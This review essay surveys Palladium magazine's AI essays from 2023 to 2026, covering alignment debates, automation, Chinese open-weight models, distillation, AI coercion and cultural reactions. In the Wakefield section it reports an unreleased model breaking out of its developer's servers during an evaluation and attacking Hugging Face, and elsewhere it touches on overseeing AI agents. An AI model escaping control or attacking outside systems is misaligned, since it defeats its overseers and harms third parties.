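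Tivy's first reason is that values depend on assumptions about the world, which a successful agent changes. He thought liberty had become a much less clear idea in America since the eighteenth century because it had succeeded. His second reason is that a large system needs specialised parts, which develop their own interests. Once the system has conquered the world, it has no outside enemy to hold the parts together. His third reason draws on Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Tivy took this and related theorems to suggest that no agent can fully predict its own behaviour. He also pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, had looked for designs with provably stable values and failed.

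These theorems don't support so broad a conclusion. They rule out certain complete guarantees, but they don't show that a carefully chosen system must fail often, or soon. Tivy himself had relied on this distinction in August. Some formal definitions of intelligence are impossible to compute, but he argued that practical versions probably exist if we accept "approximation, on-average correctness, and best-effort optimization". He did not consider whether approximate alignment might be good enough too. He also implied that the theorems obstruct attempts to build agents that cooperate by reading each other's source code. But by 2014, researchers working with MIRI had described such agents for a simple game in which each player gains by betraying the other, and had used Löb's theorem, one of those he cited, to prove that the agents would cooperate.

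Tivy also treats the singleton as the only serious form of alignment, but some people who worry about AI do not want one. In *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, a LessWrong discussion of Perry's essay, the user the gears to ascension (2023) preferred AI that people could audit closely and that would offer a copy of itself to everyone. Another user, gilch, doubted that this would be enough, because without coordination as strong as a ruler's, competition or the next dangerous invention could still ruin everyone. Gilch's argument defends Tivy's premise better than Tivy did, but it does not show that alignment is impossible.

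Tivy's practical advice also changed. In August he offered a political choice that could save humanity. In November he examined the philosopher Nick Land's claim that capitalism is already an inhuman intelligence that will discard people. He accepted much of Land's diagnosis but told readers to stop worrying about humanity's long-term destiny and build up their own power. By December he thought that humans would eventually become obsolete and that a permanent barrier to AGI would itself be a singleton. He still wanted to slow the growth of computing power to give people time to adapt, which was close to Tallinn's proposal. But Tallinn wanted governments to be able to intervene so that humanity could survive, while Tivy now expected the delay mainly to make the transition less chaotic.

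#### Perry on benevolence

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) agreed with Tivy that nobody can write down a permanent set of human values, but drew the opposite conclusion. She thought what people call their values depends on their surroundings, their upbringing and sometimes trauma. Someone who keeps choosing harsh friends in the hope of winning a parent's approval may sincerely say they want love and safety. An AI that pursued those stated wishes could make things worse for them.

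Perry's objection also applies to Tallinn's suggestion that developers could avoid much of the philosophical difficulty by programming an AI to work out what people want. Perry thought this still assumed a final answer and relied on the machine to find it. Tallinn's approach could withstand the objection if the AI kept asking and revising its answer, but people would then need to remain able to correct it.

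Perry's alternative is a chatbot that helps people understand themselves. In her example, a man called Jimmy comes home miserable after a girl doesn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks him to name the feeling, recall five or six other times he felt it, and look for what they have in common. Over time he might come to see "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought that he can question. The chatbot gives no advice and has no goals of its own. Perry believed people could build useful AI this way without making it an agent.

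In the fullest reply on LessWrong, Viliam liked the idea of using AI for self-improvement but thought Perry had overlooked everyone who would build something else. He noted that people were already running GPT in loops so it could plan its own next steps. He compared her proposal to refusing to press a button that will change the world while more and more people get access to it. He also suggested that an AI could protect people from murder and torture and otherwise leave them free, so a benevolent AI would not necessarily need a complete list of values. Even Jimmy's chatbot worried him, because the company behind it could read his secrets and steer him towards its own products.

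Viliam was right about agents. By 2026 Anthropic was measuring how well its staff could oversee AI agents on its own systems and intervene in what they did. Perry's objection to a single, permanent list of values still holds, but she needed some way to deal with people who ignore her advice. She may have been right that fear of an arms race was helping to create one, but companies also build agents because customers will pay for them.

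#### Khurana on automation

In *The Threat of Automation Is a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Palladium, 2019), Ryan Khurana had made a similar argument about false beliefs. He argued that managers automate because their competitors do, treat each failure as temporary, and invest less in their workers. They divide jobs into simple, measurable tasks that a machine might one day do, many of which are done for now by low-paid workers. The company can look more efficient for a while, even as it loses knowledge that its experienced workers could never fully write down. Khurana wanted workers to have a say in how companies adopt new tools, as German unions do.

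Tesla's trouble with robots fits Khurana's argument well, but the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, fit it less well because they involved a flight-control system that Boeing had left out of the operations manual. Khurana also cited bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived because the machines made branches cheaper to run and tellers could spend more time on customer service. That example is weaker now because American banks have cut many teller jobs since about 2010 as customers moved online.

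Khurana's prediction about the technology has fared worse. He wrote that nothing in deep learning came close to replacing human workers completely on complex tasks, and that it probably never would. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models were improving so quickly at skills relevant to AI research that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. This makes it unsafe to assume that complex work will remain out of reach, though it doesn't show that companies can do without researchers.

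The economic part of his argument has held up better. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves some problems only humans can solve, and that people can find well-paid work solving them. If Jones is right, companies that neglect their workers will run short of the skills they need most. His argument would not apply to the AGI that Tivy discusses, which by definition would leave no such problems in cognitive work. Until someone builds AGI, managers can still make the mistake Khurana described, and they are more likely to if they believe AGI is about to arrive.

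## Palladium's AI essays from 2024 to 2026

Milton's author page lists nothing after November 2023, and Burja was running Palladium by early 2024. The magazine's later essays on AI are therefore not evidence of Milton's editing.

In May 2024 Palladium published *My Last Five Years of Work* by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Balwit, then 25, thought the next three years might be among her last working years because AI would soon do most knowledge work. The business press picked up that estimate, but she was more interested in whether people could be happy without jobs. She looked at research on unemployment to see how much of the harm comes from losing the work itself rather than income and status. She had less to say about the harder political question of who would support everyone.

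Between mid-November 2025 and mid-November 2026, the magazine published 16 essays on AI or closely related subjects such as compute and robotic warfare. One of them sets out a programme that a government could adopt.

### Free models and public money

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A week earlier Anthropic had re-released its Fable model after the US government restricted it as a possible cyberweapon. K3 performed about as well as Fable on benchmarks, and nobody could monitor what people did with it. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release squeezed "a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate" into one news cycle.

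A month later, Francis (2026) argued in *American AI May Not Survive Chinese Open-Source* that such releases could ruin American AI companies. Research and training can take more than half of what a leading company spends on compute. The rest goes to inference, or running the finished model for customers. A business that hosts a free model pays only for inference, so it can charge less. Francis suspects that the Chinese developers also saved on training through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

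Other countries eventually matched America's atomic weapons and stealth aircraft. Francis thinks the first country to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might instead keep its lead for good. He therefore finds it "an almost comical mistake of history" that the technology depends on private investors and on customers who want help with programming or recipes.

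One response would be a "soft ban", in which regulatory pressure keeps large companies away from Chinese models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official now at OpenAI, had suggested that the government might be tempted to try this. Francis thinks it could help the American companies keep their industrial customers, but foreign developers could still distil any model on public sale.

Francis prefers a subsidy, in which the government would guarantee or finance training runs, keep the full-strength models for itself and its partners, and let the companies sell weakened versions. In time the government would pay for all further training and be the only user of the results. Anthropic already does something similar, since Fable is a reduced version of Mythos, a model available only to the government and selected cybersecurity customers. Tivy told Tallinn in 2019 that the state might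 have to take over AI development, and Francis describes how the state could pay for it.

Francis is the chief executive of Abel Police, an AI company that serves law enforcement. It is hard to tell whether his company would benefit from his plan. Cheap open-weight models could lower its costs, but the plan would favour the government's partners, and a police supplier might hope to become one.

#### How much distillation explains

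Some distillation probably happened. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. But Francis calls distillation only a leading theory and doesn't estimate how much of K3's performance it explains. K3 appeared so soon after Fable's return that any copying must have relied mostly on earlier access or older models.

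*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes another way Chinese developers can improve their models. In this feedback loop, cheap, open models attract users, and wide use helps developers improve the next version. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Mythos is a better test because the public could never use it. In June 2026, a Chinese developer released a model that may match Mythos on cybersecurity, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. If the model does match Mythos, withholding a model does not stop a rival from catching up.

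This creates a dilemma for Francis. If Chinese models are strong mainly because they are distilled from American ones, they will struggle to pull ahead, and bankrupting the American companies would cut off the answers Chinese models are trained on. If distillation matters less, keeping the best American models off the market would cost American companies revenue without slowing China much. Francis could reply that stalling the race is enough for Beijing if it cannot win.

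#### Whether free models ruin the laboratories

Chinese models have won users. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of the traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models, according to Lawfare. The think tank CEPA says K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and is nearly as capable.

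Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic processed only about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but received roughly half of all spending. On those figures, customers paid about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for the rest. OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market, because it makes switching between models unusually easy. Francis acknowledges that businesses may keep choosing American models at a higher price, and notes that investors value the leading companies at close to $1 trillion.

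American companies can therefore lose most of the volume and keep much of the revenue, provided enough customers need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate AI work does not require the smartest system. Revenue also depends heavily on how long each new model stays ahead. A drug company can recover its research costs while a patent keeps copies off the market, but an AI company has only the months before a free model nearly matches its own.

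Analysts disagree about whether that is long enough. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expected the leading companies to be fine, while Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground. Thompson also wanted the United States to support its own open models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for them. Francis doesn't consider this option, which would give people an American alternative to K3 but would not help Anthropic or OpenAI recover their training costs.

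#### Whether a lead could be permanent

The idea of a permanent lead is the weakest part of the argument. Self-improving AI would speed up a follower's research as well as the leader's. If capability doubles every six months in both countries and one country starts six months behind, it will always have half the leader's capability and remain six months behind.

A short lead could still be decisive if research accelerated so sharply that six months brought progress that now takes decades. Otherwise the leader would have to stop the follower from catching up. Francis suggests in a single sentence that advanced models could do this by disrupting other states' ability to train their own. His case depends heavily on that suggestion, but carrying it out against China would mean sabotaging a nuclear power, and he does not discuss how China might respond.

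In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also questions the belief that the first country to build AGI wins a permanent strategic advantage, and warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of the race could do more harm than the threat itself.

Francis also says nothing about oversight, including what Congress, the courts or outside evaluators would be allowed to inspect. Under his plan, the government would have the strongest models in the country while everyone else got weakened versions. The omission is surprising in a magazine about how ruling groups use power. A government could subsidise training and still accept inspection, but Francis would have to add that condition to his plan.

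### AI as a tool of coercion

Palladium published Max Bessler's *The Limits of AI as an Economic Weapon* in October 2026. According to the magazine's summary, Bessler warned that the same split between premium American models and cheap Chinese ones could deny the United States one of its best tools for economic coercion.

Just Security defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another nation. Withholding works only if the other country has no acceptable substitute. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on a downloaded Chinese model has less to fear from an American cut-off. China can't switch off that model either, although it could refuse to share the next one. A divided market therefore weakens the pressure that either the United States or China can apply by withholding AI.

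American policy may encourage other countries to look for substitutes for American AI. Lawfare notes that governments everywhere learn from it when Washington shows that access can disappear overnight. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". The Trump administration is trying to keep allies on American AI, and 35 countries have signed a declaration under its Pax Silica initiative. Many governments will probably use both American and Chinese models. Another Lawfare essay predicts that no country will win outright, because the countries adopting AI are hedging too deliberately.

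The United States would keep some leverage wherever second best is not good enough, such as in defending banks and power grids against the newest cyberattacks. Control of chips gives it more leverage, although Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that algorithmic advances have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

Francis's plan would make Bessler's problem worse. Washington can't threaten to withdraw models it has never let other countries use, and the weakened versions on sale would be easier to replace with free Chinese ones. Washington could share the strongest models with close allies, as it does with some weapons, but that would give it little leverage over other countries.

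### Misreading China and measuring groups of agents

Farrell Gregory's *Rationalism and Divergent Sinomodernity*, also from October 2026, asks why Americans who forecast AI capabilities misread China. Francis's essay may contain one such misreading. He openly simplifies by treating China as "a homogeneous and rational actor", which makes releases by several rival companies look like one plan to cripple an American industry. But Luong's feedback loop suggests that companies that give models away may simply want more users and better products.

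In *Measuring the Swarm Economy*, Gavin Morrison argued that existing benchmarks fail to capture the growing abilities of systems of many AI agents, and called for new measures. Tests of a single agent can miss what a group does, since agents can divide a task or share what they find.

### From climate change to AI

*Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) began with an incident from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wakefield, a geographer who teaches urban planning at Florida Atlantic University, was more worried by the calls for tighter control that followed than by the incident itself. In her view, AI is taking over the role climate change played in the culture of the 2010s.

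Wakefield argues that both movements place catastrophe beyond some threshold and give experts the authority to keep everyone on the safe side of it. The climate scientist Johan Rockström proposed planetary boundaries around a "safe operating space for humanity", and AI companies now set capability thresholds for their models. She sees the same change in the phrase "frontier model", which used to mean a leading system and came to mean one for specialists to guard. In 2023 an influential paper defined such models by the severe dangers they might pose, four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Britain renamed its AI taskforce to match.

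Wakefield prefers the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's idea of the frontier. He thought the American West had changed the settlers as much as they changed it. She hopes that people who experiment freely with AI will create new kinds of art and technology, and fears that early guardrails will prevent this.

The resemblance Wakefield describes is real, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. Experts also set thresholds for radiation and lead in drinking water, and those dangers are real. Wakefield accepts that AI carries some real risks, such as a hack of the Pentagon. Yet she describes an attack that did occur, and a few paragraphs later compares stories of AI models going rogue with climate catastrophes "that had not occurred".

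Wakefield's history of the word "resilience" is more useful. In the 1970s, the ecologist C.S. Holling used it to mean a system's ability to absorb shocks and keep working, and he treated sudden changes as normal. Governments and foundations later turned it into a reason to hold systems below a threshold. Holling's version suggests preparing hospitals, banks and networks to recover from AI accidents as well as trying to prevent them, but Wakefield doesn't develop this policy.

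Palladium introduced the essay with the claim that people now see AI, rather than climate change, as the greatest danger to the planet. Wakefield wrote only that climate change had begun to lose its central place in culture. Polls support her more cautious wording. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) found that 64 per cent of people in 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious problem, while 26 per cent said the same of AI. That survey predates most of the events she describes, but Cymposium (2026) reports a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 44 per cent of Americans still worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the highest figure on record. Artists, churches and politicians may have shifted their attention to AI faster than the public has.

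Wakefield and Francis, whose essays appeared three weeks apart, disagree about who should have the best models. Wakefield complains about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and wants Americans to be able to "train, modify, break, and remake" the freest models available. Francis would withhold the strongest models from the public. By 2026, Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models, so the freedom Wakefield wants depends partly on the releases that Francis sees as an economic attack.

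### Who writes about AI for Palladium

Like Wakefield, several other contributors wrote about what AI means to people. Megan Agathon argued that machine-made content trains viewers to want conformity. James Poulos, an author and editor, described a spiritual turn in the approach to superintelligence. Duncan Umphrey compared the theologies of the Vatican and Anthropic, and Garrett W. Ennis wrote about AI as a mirror of the self. Evan Zimmerman traced the fear of inventions back to ancient myths. In a story he takes from Petronius, the emperor Tiberius has the inventor of flexible glass killed because he fears it will put glassmakers out of work, so the danger comes from the ruler rather than the invention.

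Ben Landau-Taylor, who has worked at Burja's firm, Bismarck Analysis, had made a similar argument three months before Wakefield. He wrote that society has believed itself to be on the brink of technological apocalypse since the First World War, with only the technology changing.

Other contributors focused more on institutions. John Severini wrote that robotic warfare is moving the source of state power from citizens to firms, which would affect any government that depends on its people to fight. Daniel Painter called for a market to connect American capital with the demand for compute, while Charles Rosenbauer thought the real shortage was of ideas for using computers. Matt Duffy hoped AI would force schools to measure what matters, and Snezana Gvozdenovic considered whether it would rescue or ruin scientific publishing.

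Judging by the magazine's own summaries, seven of the 16 essays are mainly about culture or belief. Six deal with war, trade, finance, forecasting or measurement, areas where a government could act. Francis wants the government to pay for training, and a public body could develop the measures that Morrison wants.

Few of these writers are regulars. Landau-Taylor is the only one of the 16 who published another article in Palladium that year, a report on Brazilian politics. Khurana, whose essay on automation the magazine reprinted in 2023, returned in December 2025 to write about beauty. Tivy and Perry, who together wrote four of the main essays in the 2023 AI issue, published nothing in the magazine in those 12 months.
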